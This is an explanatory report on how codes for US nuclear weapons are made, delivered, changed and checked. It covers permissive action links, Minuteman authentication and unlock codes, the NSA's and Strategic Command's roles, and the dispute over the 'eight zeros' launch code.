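# Who Makes and Holds the Codes: Key Custody and Control of Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons

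## What does a code on a weapon do, and what work keeps it secret?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a US nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, starting with its weapons in Europe. Before then, whoever had the weapon could in practice use it. With a lock, that person also needs the code, which someone else may hold.

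Somebody has to generate the codes for these locks, distribute them, load them into the weapons, change them and destroy the old ones. This work is called code management. A custodian is a person or body that holds codes, keys or the weapons themselves on behalf of others. Custodians formally have no say in the use of a weapon. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, states that the president has sole authority to employ US nuclear weapons.

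The same chapter describes a PAL as a device, in or attached to a weapon system, that prevents arming or launching until someone inserts a prescribed code. It is one part of "use control", the design features and procedures that allow authorized use and guard against deliberate unauthorized use. Insiders use the term "always/never rule" for the two demands that the weapon always work when the president orders it and never go off otherwise. A PAL helps meet the second demand at some risk to the first, because the weapon can't be used if its code is missing. An older manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), says that PALs delay an unauthorized person but does not guarantee that they will stop that person.

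Not every US weapon has a PAL. Land-based missiles, for instance, need a code from outside before the crew can launch, and that code works on the launch system. Most of the public detail about how people handle codes comes from one such missile, the Minuteman III, so much of what follows is about its codes. The custody problems are similar enough to those of a bomb with a PAL that most of the lessons apply to both.

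### Why the locks began in Europe

By 1962 the United States had spread nuclear weapons across NATO's commands, including warheads on missiles in Italy and Turkey and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what it would take to put locks on them. Wiesner replied on 29 May, and on 6 June Kennedy issued his decision as the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), with Wiesner's reply attached.

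Wiesner listed four possible purposes for the locks, in order of technical difficulty. A lock could guard against a single deranged individual. It could satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States keep control. It could prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle. Or it could make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force. He thought existing measures had met the first aim in part, and that the last was out of reach until engineers could build weapons that destroyed themselves when tampered with. He believed the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a lone individual and would deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. His review did not cover the legal question.

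Most bombs and longer-range warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset numerical code. Some bombs would temporarily have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug instead.

Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the combinations. If circumstances demanded it, the American custodial officer in the field could have the combination himself, which would put the weapon back in the same state of readiness, and under the same control, as before. Wiesner called this "a communication and management problem", simple or complex depending on which level held the combinations and whether different weapons had different ones. The decision to buy locks therefore settled very little about who could use the weapons, because the same lock could move control to a distant headquarters or leave it with a captain at the airfield.

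Kennedy had five options for which weapons to fit with locks. The narrowest covered the missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied alert bombs, and would cost about $3 million. He chose the widest, which covered weapons for both American and allied forces, including those on carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and be completed in August 1964. Concern about allies alone would not have required locks on the Americans' own weapons. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority.

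### One code, from making to destruction

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes US federal standards for cryptography, the use of secret codes and keys to protect information. Its civilian guidance compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe is no use against someone who has the combination, according to Route Fifty's *If crypto keys aren't protected, they can't protect data* (2011). NIST recommends protecting secret keys from disclosure and all keys from modification. With weapons, there is a further danger that a custodian will fail to hand over the code. It therefore makes sense to ask, at each stage, what the person doing the work could learn, withhold or alter.

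**Generation.** Whoever makes a code may be the first to know it, and could also fail to issue it or issue a value that does not match the one at the other end. The National Security Agency, the US code-making and signals intelligence agency, supplies the raw material for Minuteman codes, and much of the preparation happens on the missile bases. Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security* describes the "codes flight" at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a small unit that receives codes from US Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, then generates, verifies and issues what the launch centres and missiles need.

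The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require that unit's computer to verify check numbers calculated by a different computer, at Strategic Command, before the unit uses a squadron's data. A check number is a short value computed from a longer set of data; if the data change, the number should change too. Anyone who has had access to the current code values, or to the code-processing computers while they were preparing current data, also needs an escort to enter a launch centre or silo that contains the codes.

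**Delivery.** Couriers then carry the codes, which are sometimes physical objects. A courier could lose a code, deliver it late, deliver something else in its place, or read it if it is in readable form. The Air Force's main defence is a rule that no individual, courier team or installation team may have any combination of codes and devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

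The people who handle the codes are still the weak point in keeping them secure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three members of a launch crew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. The Air Force removed all three from missile duty and docked their pay. It also sanctioned six more officers, including two squadron commanders.

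Encryption solves part of the courier problem, because it keeps couriers from learning the codes they carry, but it can't ensure that they arrive. In the early 2000s Sandia National Laboratories, which designs PALs, delivered new code-management equipment for weapons in Europe, including field hardware that fits in a kit the size of a small suitcase. According to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*, the equipment lets a team recode a suitable weapon without exposing the lock's data at any point. The laboratory refers to "no-knowledge systems".

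Whoever loads the code into a weapon could load the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose, and without a test nobody might notice until the order came to use the weapon. A Minuteman missile must therefore return a verification number that matches the one the base computed, and the warhead normally goes on only after it has done so. In a separate check of the missile computer's memory, nobody who has seen the expected answer for a silo may enter that silo until the computer has produced its own answer and someone has verified it.

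The Air Force changes its Minuteman codes every year. At Minot in 2017, this took about three weeks for 150 missiles. A sergeant there said the reason was the same as for updating a password (Audit, 2017, *Deter and defend*). Changing the codes limits the damage from any unnoticed leak.

This is also probably the stage at which a custodian matters most. Someone who can replace a code, rather than only know it, could in principle leave every other holder, including the lawful authority, with a number that no longer works. Launch crews have standing orders that reflect this concern. At any sign of an unauthorized code or key change, they must immediately send a command to halt it.

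Until recently, changing the codes meant sending a team to every silo. In August 2024 the Air Force announced its first force-wide remote change. *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change* (Noffsinger, 2024) reports that launch crews transmitted the new keys and codes to the missiles from their own control centres. The method replaces physical code changes at 450 silos a year and cuts the time the silos stand open by 1,800 hours. Far fewer people now handle a code at the missile, and security depends more on the crews who transmit the codes, the units that prepare the material and the cryptographic equipment between them.

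**Destruction.** An old code is harmless only once the weapon stops accepting it. Until then, a copy would be valuable to a custodian who kept one. Two people must therefore control any device that holds readable codes until someone has overwritten or destroyed the data or a new code has replaced them. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022), which cover aircraft that can launch the missiles from the air, require erasure of the key data when an aircraft comes off alert. If the crew cannot confirm that a key device has been erased, the device stays under guard as if its data were live until new data replace the old.

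### Splitting the secret and watching the hands

Many of these rules apply one of two older ideas. Split knowledge means dividing a secret so that no person or team ever has all of it. The two-person rule means nobody works alone.

NIST's entry for *split knowledge* gives a looser and a stricter version of the first idea. In the looser version, separate people keep separate parts of the secret. Suppose a safe has the four-digit combination 7291, and one person knows 72 while another knows 91. Neither knows the full combination, but each has only 100 possibilities left to try instead of 10,000. The stricter version requires that a share reveal nothing about the secret, except perhaps its length. For the same safe, the first person could get a random number, say 4835, and the second the difference between it and the combination, 2456. The two numbers add up to 7291 (any fifth digit in the sum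 is dropped), but either one alone leaves all 10,000 combinations equally likely. NIST's definition also covers larger groups, in which any k of n holders can rebuild the key.

The airborne launch system physically splits its key into two halves, each in its own device. Two locks secure them once loaded, and no one person may have the means to open both. The rules also bar a code custodian from serving on an airborne launch crew at the same time, and from qualifying for one until the current unlock codes expire.

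Unlike split knowledge, which concerns what people know, the two-person rule concerns what they do. The Department of Defense requires at least two cleared people whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorized step. The Air Force regulation *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) let people break the rule when an emergency immediately threatened personnel or the security of a weapon, but specified that war-plan exercises were not emergencies.

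Neither measure helps if both people agree to cheat. As a side effect, both measures increase the number of people who can refuse to unlock a weapon. If a weapon needs two halves of a code, neither holder can unlock it alone, but either can keep it locked.

### Shared secrets and signatures

The codes described so far are mostly shared secrets, so both ends must hold matching information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* describes a manual code change in which airmen replaced two sets of codes for every missile, one at the launch centre and one at the missile, miles away. How a modern PAL stores and checks its code is classified, but with any plain shared secret, somebody has to guard the end that checks the code as carefully as the end that sends it. If several people hold the secret, the code alone cannot show which of them used it.

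A digital signature instead uses a pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. To sign an order or a piece of software, a computer condenses it into a short digest, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to produce one. The US standard, NIST's *FIPS 186-5*, states, "Only the user that possesses the private key can perform signature generation."

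A machine that checks signatures therefore does not need to contain the secret that makes them. An enemy who captured one would not learn how to sign for the rest, and the thousands of people who maintain such machines would have no signing secret to steal. The public key still needs protection, because anyone who replaces it chooses whose signatures the machine will accept. The drawback is that whoever has the private key holds all of the ability to approve, whereas custody of a shared secret is spread over everyone who holds it at either end. A valid signature also shows only that someone used the private key, not that they had the right to use it.

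### Does the person who runs the lock control the weapon?

Custodians could have veto power, the ability to stop a weapon or force from being used, or directive power, the ability to make it act. Latent command is directive power that a custodian has in practice because of a technical role, though no law or order grants it.

People can veto a weapon's use at many stages of code management. If someone fails to deliver a code, loads it wrongly or replaces it without telling anyone, the weapon will not work. Those stages offer fewer ways to gain directive power. A custodian who has only a bomb's unlock code still needs the bomb, an aircraft and a crew willing to fly it. Wiesner's custodial officer was much closer to directive power, because he had charge of the weapon and carried its combination. A person who signs the software of an autonomous force might be closer still, because that software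 can include the instructions the machines will follow. How much control a custodian has depends on what else the weapon needs before it will act, and on who supplies it.

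## How does proving an order differ from unlocking a weapon?

A US nuclear order uses different codes for people and equipment. An authentication code proves to people that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. An unlock code operates equipment such as a PAL or a Minuteman launch system. On Minuteman missiles, it is also called an "enable code".

Official documents treat proving an order and unlocking a weapon as separate jobs. The U.S. Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls PALs "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on the use of nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain Strategic Command's 2020 instruction on testing nuclear forces. According to Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), the instruction's launch timeline covers receiving, decoding,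 validating and authenticating the message, and then lists PAL operations as a separate item.

### The president's card

The president's "nuclear codes" are used to confirm his identity. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls it a common misconception that they unlock the weapons. The president carries a plastic card, nicknamed the "biscuit", with a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates each day. When he announces a decision to use nuclear weapons, officers at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, challenge him to prove who he is, and he answers with the code. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also describes the codes as a means of identifying him.

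The code on the card therefore proves an order to people and does not unlock any weapon. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose cannons* that the military has always held the codes that authorize a launch. In an Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button* (Wiese), an officer says that two agencies provide the president and launch crews with the codes "needed to enable and launch" a Minuteman. Read literally, that contradicts Blair and Knight-Boyle, but the officer may have been grouping together codes that serve different purposes.

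Knight-Boyle repeats accounts that Bill Clinton mislaid his card for months, that Jimmy Carter sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt on his life. If the code really changes every day, it is hard to see how nobody noticed Clinton's loss for months, so at least one of these reports is probably incomplete. A president without the card cannot prove his identity in the normal way, but the command centre still has everything it needs to send an order that crews would accept.

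The officers cannot tell from the president's correct answer whether his order is lawful or sensible. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask the president what was happening and bring in senior advisers. They can do this because they are people, but the president does not legally need anyone's agreement.

### From the command centre to the crews

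Once the officers are satisfied, they turn the decision into an emergency action message, the coded message that carries a US nuclear order to the forces. According to Knight-Boyle, it is about 150 characters long and contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and unlock codes. The centre could send it within a minute. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) lists the same contents.

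The claim that both codes travel in one message comes from former insiders and the press, and the current format could differ. Knight-Boyle interviewed Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, but she cites a 2017 Bloomberg graphic for the contents of the message. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (Jacobson, 2018), and for later practice he drew on conversations with senior generals.

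The command centre and its alternates hold the codes that go into the message before any order is given. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a second centre at Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska that can also send emergency action messages. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes two types of aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground. Without these backups, a president who survived an attack on the Pentagon could prove his identity with his card and still have no way to launch a missile.

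The crews then check the message against sealed authenticators, cards kept in a locked container. The command centre must already have the code it will send, and the crew must have the card to compare it with. Under the U.S. Air Force's safety rules for Minuteman, both officers in a launch crew must authenticate the order before they send any command to enable or launch. Commanders may depart from many of the rules in an emergency, but never from the one that forbids using a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order. The check restrains people rather than equipment, so if the card is missing or the codes don't match, the crew must stop even if every piece of equipment is ready. Submarine crews might want more proof. Blair writes that if an order to fire came without any earlier rise in alert, they would surface to confirm it.

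A match shows only that whoever composed the message had the right code. Crews assume the president gave the order, but they can't check this because his card isn't part of the comparison. Blair recalls that during the Cold War, launch officers like him could not have distinguished an order the president had approved from one someone else had sent with the proper codes.

The check also depends on a person doing it. If a computer compared the codes and then launched the weapon itself, the authentication code would in effect become another unlock code. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites Congress's policy statement, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities" or the principle that carrying out an order requires positive human actions.

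### Unlocking and launching

The crews now set the missiles' targets according to the strike plan and enter the unlock code from the message, which enables the missiles. An Air Force code controller quoted by Wiese compares enabling a missile to cocking a single-action pistol, which can't fire until it is cocked. If the code is missing or wrong, the missile will not respond to a launch command, even if the crew are sure the president wants it launched.

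Launch crews are not supposed to have the unlock code before the message arrives. The U.S. Air Force requires escorts for people who have seen current codes, and it also restricts when crews may sleep. Normally one of the two officers in a launch centre may sleep, but both must stay awake if there is a visitor. The Air Force makes an exception for visits by a few senior commanders, but only if they don't know the current unlock values and other conditions are met.

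The last step needs keys and switches but no further code. The two officers in a crew turn them together, which sends one launch vote to the missiles. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch needs only two votes. As Knight-Boyle points out, six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. The other crews can send a command that blocks a launch, and they must do so at once if they see signs of an unauthorized attempt. If the launch is authorized, several crews can override a single crew that tries to block it.

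On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the launch key, and four people reportedly have to take part. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived, compared with as little as two minutes for Minuteman missiles.

### What each code gives its holder

If someone other than the president obtains one or both codes and can send the crews a correctly formatted message, what that person can do depends on whether the crews are loyal. A loyal crew acts only on an order it believes to be valid, while a disloyal crew would launch without one. The table applies to Minuteman missiles whose crews do not already know the unlock code. Its last column applies when at least two crews are disloyal.

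| Codes the person has | With loyal crews | With disloyal crews |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication code only | Can make a false order look genuine, but the missiles stay locked | Nothing more, because these crews need no convincing and the missiles stay locked |
| Unlock code only | The crews reject the order and do not enter the code | The crews can unlock the missiles and vote to launch, unless other crews block them |
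| Both | The crews may launch, believing that the president gave the order | The crews can launch, and the other crews may believe the order too |
| Neither | Nothing | The missiles stay locked |

An impostor can use a stolen authentication code only to deceive a crew that wants to obey the law. Authentication protects honest crews from that deception, but it can't stop officers who have already decided to launch on their own. The lock guards against those officers because they need the unlock code to fire. If different people hold the two codes, an impostor who has stolen an authentication code still can't get a missile to fire, and a rogue crew needs outside help to unlock the weapon.

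Someone with both codes and loyal crews poses the greatest danger, because he needs no accomplices in the launch centres. Other crews' power to block a launch would be of little help, because they would have received the same message, found that it matched their own authenticators, and seen no reason to block it.

In all four cases, the holder cannot force a launch if the crews refuse even a genuine order, because at least two crews still have to turn their keys.

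The table is based on crews needing a code from outside to launch. If they didn't need one, two disloyal crews could fire without receiving either code. Authentication would be the only check, and it works only on people willing to respect it. US submarines were in roughly this position for decades. The Department of Defense finished fitting a coded control device to their missiles in 1997. Until then, Knight-Boyle writes, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders still had the technical ability to launch. Blair (2015) claims that Minuteman crews knew their unlock code before 1977, though the Air Force has denied this.

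### When one message carries both codes

The lock still prevents a crew from launching on its own when the codes are sent together, because the crew has its authenticators but no unlock code until an order comes.

The command centre that sends the order holds both codes together before the president has said anything, and so do its alternates. The code he reads from his card is meant to persuade the officers there to send the message, but according to public accounts, nothing in the message depends on that code. Procedure, training and the presence of colleagues stop the staff from sending an order without him. The officer in charge of the war room may be a colonel or a one-star general or admiral. These officers have no authority to order a nuclear strike, but they work with all the codes that such an order requires.

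This gap between having the authority and having the codes has long existed. During the Cold War, presidents authorized some senior commanders to order nuclear strikes if an attack cut off the country's leaders, so the military distributed the codes among its command posts. Blair reports that Clinton withdrew that authority in about 1993 but left the codes where they were.

Codes also can't do much about honest mistakes by the people who hold them. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He gives no further details, so it is unclear what would have stopped the crews from acting on it.

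Once the president had authorized a limited strike, the military would have the unlock codes for selected further strikes, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. The military would assume that later orders followed his guidance, and he would not have to authenticate himself again. A president who thought he was approving one strike at a time might therefore have given the military the codes for several.

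Speed is much of the reason for accepting the risks of sending both codes in a single message. In Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack, the president decides about 17 minutes after the enemy launch, the order goes out within the next three minutes, and the first warheads land on the United States ten minutes or less after that. If two centres each held one of the codes, both would have to survive and both messages would have to get through. As with any split code, either holder could also block a lawful order. A single message makes the weapons more likely to work whenever the president orders their use, but it gives weaker protection against an order he never gave.

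Strategic Command's measurements focus on the first of those aims. Its 2020 instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the chance that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. Hayes objects that the calculation used to plan strikes assumes someone issued the order properly. A force could score highly on both measures and still obey a false order that carried the right codes.

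One proposed reform would require the secretary of defence to confirm that any order for the first use of nuclear weapons came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Blair considers this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, partly because an intruder in the computer networks might one day fake a president's commands and authentication. The checks would help officers in the war room tell a genuine order from a false one. But the war room could still send a complete order without either official unless one of them held a code that the order required.

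## Who makes, delivers and changes the codes for US nuclear weapons?

The officers in the war room send codes that others make. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, makes at least some of them. Strategic Command passes code data to the missile bases, where small units prepare it for use. Engineers at Sandia design the equipment that puts codes into bombs. Because the NSA comes first in this sequence, it is an obvious place to look for latent command and an obvious candidate to hold the codes for autonomous forces.

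### What officials say about the NSA's part

The US government's official name for the material is "Nuclear Command and Control Information Assurance Material". NIST defines it as whatever the government needs to ensure that its forces release a nuclear weapon when the president directs, and that nobody uses one without authority. These two requirements are the always/never rule. NIST took the definition from a 2015 glossary for national security systems, which in turn drew it from an NSA policy. The NSA therefore has rules for this material, but the definition does not specify which codes it includes or who makes them.

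The agency's charter, the Department of Defense's *National Security Agency/Central Security Service (NSA/CSS)* (2010), does not mention nuclear codes. It makes the NSA's director responsible for critical parts of a key management infrastructure "as required", and for any other duties that the president, the secretary of defence or certain other officials assign. Nuclear code work could come under either heading. The NSA was a little more open in a review of its cybersecurity work in 2024, writing that it produces and distributes the "keys, codes, and other cryptographic materials" the government uses to secure weapons, satellites and communications.

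The clearest official statement comes from the Air Force officer whom Wiese quotes on enabling and launching Minuteman missiles. He was a senior code controller at a missile base in Wyoming, and he named the NSA and Strategic Command as the two suppliers of the codes but did not explain what each one supplies.

The public has to rely on journalism for a description of how the codes are produced. Marc Ambinder, who co-wrote a book on government secrecy, claimed in 2013 that the NSA generates and distributes all the unlock and launch codes for nuclear weapons. His article in The Week, *What else the NSA does*, describes a hardened, largely underground building in Maryland called the Key Support Central Facility. Workers there oversee an automated process that produces and packages physical keys, and they keep a log of breaches of communications security. According to Ambinder, there is also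 a classified backup site in the western United States. He named no sources, and his claim that the NSA handles all the codes goes further than the official statements.

### The machines in the museum

When the NSA reopened its National Cryptologic Museum in Maryland in October 2022, the exhibits included the machines it had used to make the country's nuclear codes until a couple of years earlier. According to NPR's *The revamped NSA museum opens with displays of former nuke secrets* (2022), the same server, a DEC Alpha, generated both the codes that prove an order comes from the president and the codes for operating specific weapons. Motherboard's *Museum Exhibit Casually Reveals Upgrade of US Nuke Launching System* explains that a second machine, the MP37, printed the president's laminated card.

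This is stronger evidence than Ambinder's because it comes from the museum's director, Vince Houghton, a specialist in nuclear history who works for the NSA. But the details don't quite fit together. Houghton said the machines had made codes since the 1980s, but the DEC Alpha came out in 1992, so he was probably talking about more than one generation of equipment. He also told NPR that the NSA needs supercomputers to help generate the codes, whereas Motherboard says the DEC Alpha generated the president's. The server may have done only the last stage of the work. NPR also describes the weapon codes as a way to verify that nobody has stolen the weapon, which is at best a loose description of a PAL.

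Motherboard quotes Houghton telling the Wall Street Journal that the nuclear code system "went through a dramatic change in our technology" while the museum was closed during the pandemic. The NSA put the old machines on display after an internal government review. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear weapons at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, told NPR he was shocked, because even mentioning the president's card had usually been taboo for NSA staff. Neither Motherboard nor NPR describes the new system, so anyone judging the NSA's power today has to rely on what is known about equipment it no longer uses.

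### From Strategic Command to the missiles

Strategic Command orders the yearly change of Minuteman codes. *Maintaining the fight* (McElderry, 2018) describes one such change at Minot, which covered 150 silos and 15 launch centres. In *Mission accomplished*, White quotes a squadron commander at Malmstrom who said the order came from the general in charge of Strategic Command.

The command also sends code data to the bases. Space Daily's *Updating The Code For Doomsday* (2004), a republished Air Force news story, describes the process at Minot. Code controllers in a vault on the base received the codes from Strategic Command over a fibre-optic link. They put six types of code onto various media for launch crews and maintenance teams to take into the field and install.

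While a launch centre was down for the code change, its crew could not monitor its missiles, so another centre watched them. If no other centre could, the chief of the maintenance team at the silo temporarily became responsible for the missile.

Code controllers could cause trouble because they turn Strategic Command's data into the objects that crews and maintenance teams install. Twentieth Air Force, which runs the missile bases, requires more than one person to control coded equipment. A controller at Minot said that if his unit's work was less than perfect, "many people will find out very quickly". He may have meant that mistakes show up during the code change, which would fit with the requirement that each missile return a verification number.

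The remote method that the Air Force introduced in 2024 needs far fewer people than the manual one. According to *90 MXG completes ICU II* (Post, 2024), the manual change at the base in Wyoming needed ten teams to open and prepare silos, four to change the codes, ten to guard the sites and two to carry equipment. Based on the team sizes, that was 72 to 86 people, who spent a week on each of the three squadrons. Two launch officers can now change the codes in one shift.

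The slowness of the old method offered some protection. Teams changed the codes at ten silos a day, so if the data had been faulty, they would probably have found out while most of the missiles still had their old codes. With the remote method, faulty data could reach all 150 missiles within hours, unless the crew tests a few before continuing. Crews can halt a change they think is unauthorized, but they would have less reason to halt one that came through the proper channels with the wrong data.

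### Recoding bombs

Different people handle the codes for bombs. By the mid-1990s, the military was managing permissive action link (PAL) codes with equipment that had accumulated over 30 to 40 years, much of it designed for a single type of weapon. Sandia began work on a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995 and settled on its approach in 1997. Sandia Lab News reported in January 2002 that the system had first gone into operation on 30 November 2001, for American weapons in Europe. A government plant in Kansas City built the custom hardware, and the first delivery could support fifty field kits.

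The system has parts at both headquarters and bases in the field, and includes software for transferring files. Presumably a headquarters prepares the code data and a field team loads it into the weapons. The team can do this without exposing the lock's data only if the weapon can handle encrypted codes, which the B61 bomb could not do until engineers modified it. Teams recoding older weapons may have had more chance to see a code.

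Sandia planned to replace the remaining equipment for all military and Energy Department users by early 2004, but at least part of the work took longer. *Nuclear weapons engineering*, a summary of the laboratory's achievements from about 2008, describes the system as still being introduced at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US nuclear weapons. The Defense and Energy departments still use the system to manage codes for air-delivered weapons, according to *Senior/Principal R&D Systems Engineer*, a Sandia job advertisement from early 2026. They need it for recoding, training, replacing parts with a limited life, and assembling and dismantling weapons. Some of the people who work with the code system are therefore outside the military.

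Engineers who understand a weapon's lock well may also know its weak points, so the Department of Defense (DoD) tries to keep people with that knowledge away from the weapons. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from serving on a two-person team that could reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without authorization.

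### Does the NSA have latent command?

The NSA made both the president's codes and the weapons' codes on one server, which is now in a museum. The agency might therefore seem to have had nearly everything it needed to trick loyal missile crews into launching.

The president's code wouldn't deceive a crew, because it proves his identity only to the officers in the war room. An NSA employee who learned that day's code could at most try to impersonate him to those officers, who would expect to talk to him. To deceive the crews directly, the employee would need codes that match their sealed authenticators. If Ambinder is right that the agency generates all the launch codes, it probably makes these too, but neither he, NPR nor Motherboard mentions the authenticators.

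The employee would also have to get a message to the crews. The NSA supplies cybersecurity products for the systems that carry nuclear information and looks for vulnerabilities in the software and hardware of nuclear weapon systems, so some of its staff must know these systems very well. But no public document gives the agency any part in composing or sending an order, which is the best reason to doubt that it has latent command.

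The NSA's place under the secretary of defence is weaker evidence that it lacks latent command, which is by definition power that doesn't appear on an organization chart. The agency's director works under an under secretary, and the department's chief information officer has authority over part of the NSA's cybersecurity work. Under the 2010 charter, the director must also report any activity that raises questions of legality. Supervision would make it hard for a director to misuse the agency's position, because he would need the help of subordinates who could report him, but it would do less to stop one employee acting in secret.

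Automation helps more with that problem. If machines produce and package the codes without anyone reading them, the staff who run the machines have no codes to steal. However, the people who build and maintain the machines could be better placed to compromise the codes than any clerk who handled them on paper. Ambinder is the only source for the claim that production is automated.

The NSA has a better chance of stopping a weapon than of firing one, because it could withhold codes or supply some that don't match. Minuteman codes last a year, so if the agency stopped work tomorrow, the missiles would go on accepting their current codes. If it sent mismatched codes, the checks at the base and the missile would probably reveal the problem during the yearly change. The president's card might expire sooner, since its code reportedly changes every day. In either case, officials would probably notice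 the problem in peacetime and have time to fix it.

Strategic Command is a stronger candidate for latent command than the NSA. It sends code data to the missile bases, calculates the check numbers that the bases must verify, and orders the yearly change. It also has a command centre that can send emergency action messages, and the NSA has no known equivalent. Strategic Command is therefore the only organization known both to distribute codes and to be able to send the orders that use them. But its commander has no authority to order a strike on his own, and different offices within the command may do these jobs.

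He has also helped judge how well the system works. The Department of Defense's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control System Support Staff (NSS)* (2013) put him in charge of the staff that assesses nuclear command and control and prepares a yearly report on it for the president, so to some extent he was assessing his own work. However, the department required his staff to compare their report with a separate one on nuclear surety, and wanted the two to remain "independent and competitive". The directive was due to expire in 2023 unless the department renewed it, so the arrangement may have changed.

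Supervision of this work is divided. The Department of Defense says it works with the Energy Department and the NSA to develop the measures for controlling the use of nuclear weapons. The assistant secretary who oversees the protection of coding equipment and the NSA's director work under different under secretaries, and Strategic Command answers to neither under secretary. Only the secretary of defence and his deputy have authority over all three. Sandia and Pantex belong to the Energy Department, so even the secretary of defence does not control everyone involved. This division makes it harder for one official to take over the whole process, but it also means few people are in a position to notice if too much access has built up in one place.

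Public sources don't show whether any single office can see complete codes. The Air Force bars any one person or team from holding a revealing combination of codes and devices, but an office could obey that rule and still employ two people who together hold the whole secret. Someone probably does see current codes at times, because the Air Force would otherwise have little need for its escort rule.

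It is also unclear whether the NSA supplies finished codes or only the material for making them. Ambinder writes as if the agency produces finished codes, while in Air Force accounts, base units generate codes from material that others supply. If the NSA supplies only material, it may never know the missiles' final codes. If it supplies finished codes, its machines must have held them at some point, and someone there might be able to read them. A Department of Defense instruction on protecting coding equipment might resolve some of this, but it is classified.

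## Why did parts of the military resist codes held elsewhere?

A crew that needs a code from a distant headquarters can't fire on its own, even if an enemy destroys the headquarters before anyone there sends the code. For much of the Cold War, the US Air Force, the US Navy and the British armed forces had nuclear weapons that their crews could fire without a code from outside. The best-known example is the Minuteman missile, and people still disagree about what its code was.

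### Eight zeros

*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts Blair's conversation with Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara said he had personally made sure that the Minuteman missiles had locks. Blair replied that they did, but that everyone knew the combination, and McNamara asked, "Who the hell authorized that?" Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, had set the combination to eight zeros.

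When Bruce Blair was a launch officer in the early 1970s, the crews' checklist included making sure that nobody had accidentally dialled a digit other than zero. He thought Strategic Air Command (SAC) worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order, but he cited no document for that motive.

The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether the story was true. In a reply that became public in January 2014, the Pentagon said a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, which took the wording from Foreign Policy magazine.

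Blair (2015) responded by citing the crews' technical manuals. The June 1973 edition shows a panel with eight small dials and gives their normal setting as 00000000. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on that panel, and the checklist had no step for dialling in a code. In the March 1978 edition, the panel is different and the checklist tells the crew to dial in an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair says no earlier manual in the series, which began in 1962, had mentioned unlock codes.

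The manuals don't quite prove that eight zeros were the code. According to a passage Blair quotes from the 1973 edition, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the enable command. If the equipment already stored that code, the zeros may only have been where the dials rested, and the missiles may have received a different number. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true. Blair thinks the dials had to be at zero for the switch to work, which would make the zeros a code of sorts. But his own accounts differ. In 2004 he called the zeros the "secret unlock code", but in *Mad Fiction* (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, he says that crews needed no unlock code before 1977.

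### A code kept beside the crew

Where the code was kept matters more than what it was, and SAC's official history for 1977 has stronger evidence on this. Blair quotes its account of a programme called Rivet Save. Before the programme, crews had the enable code with them in the launch centres, whatever the number was. SAC first had to remove the code to end each centre's "independent launch capability". It then installed new panels that would enable the missiles only after the crew had received an unlock code in an emergency action message.

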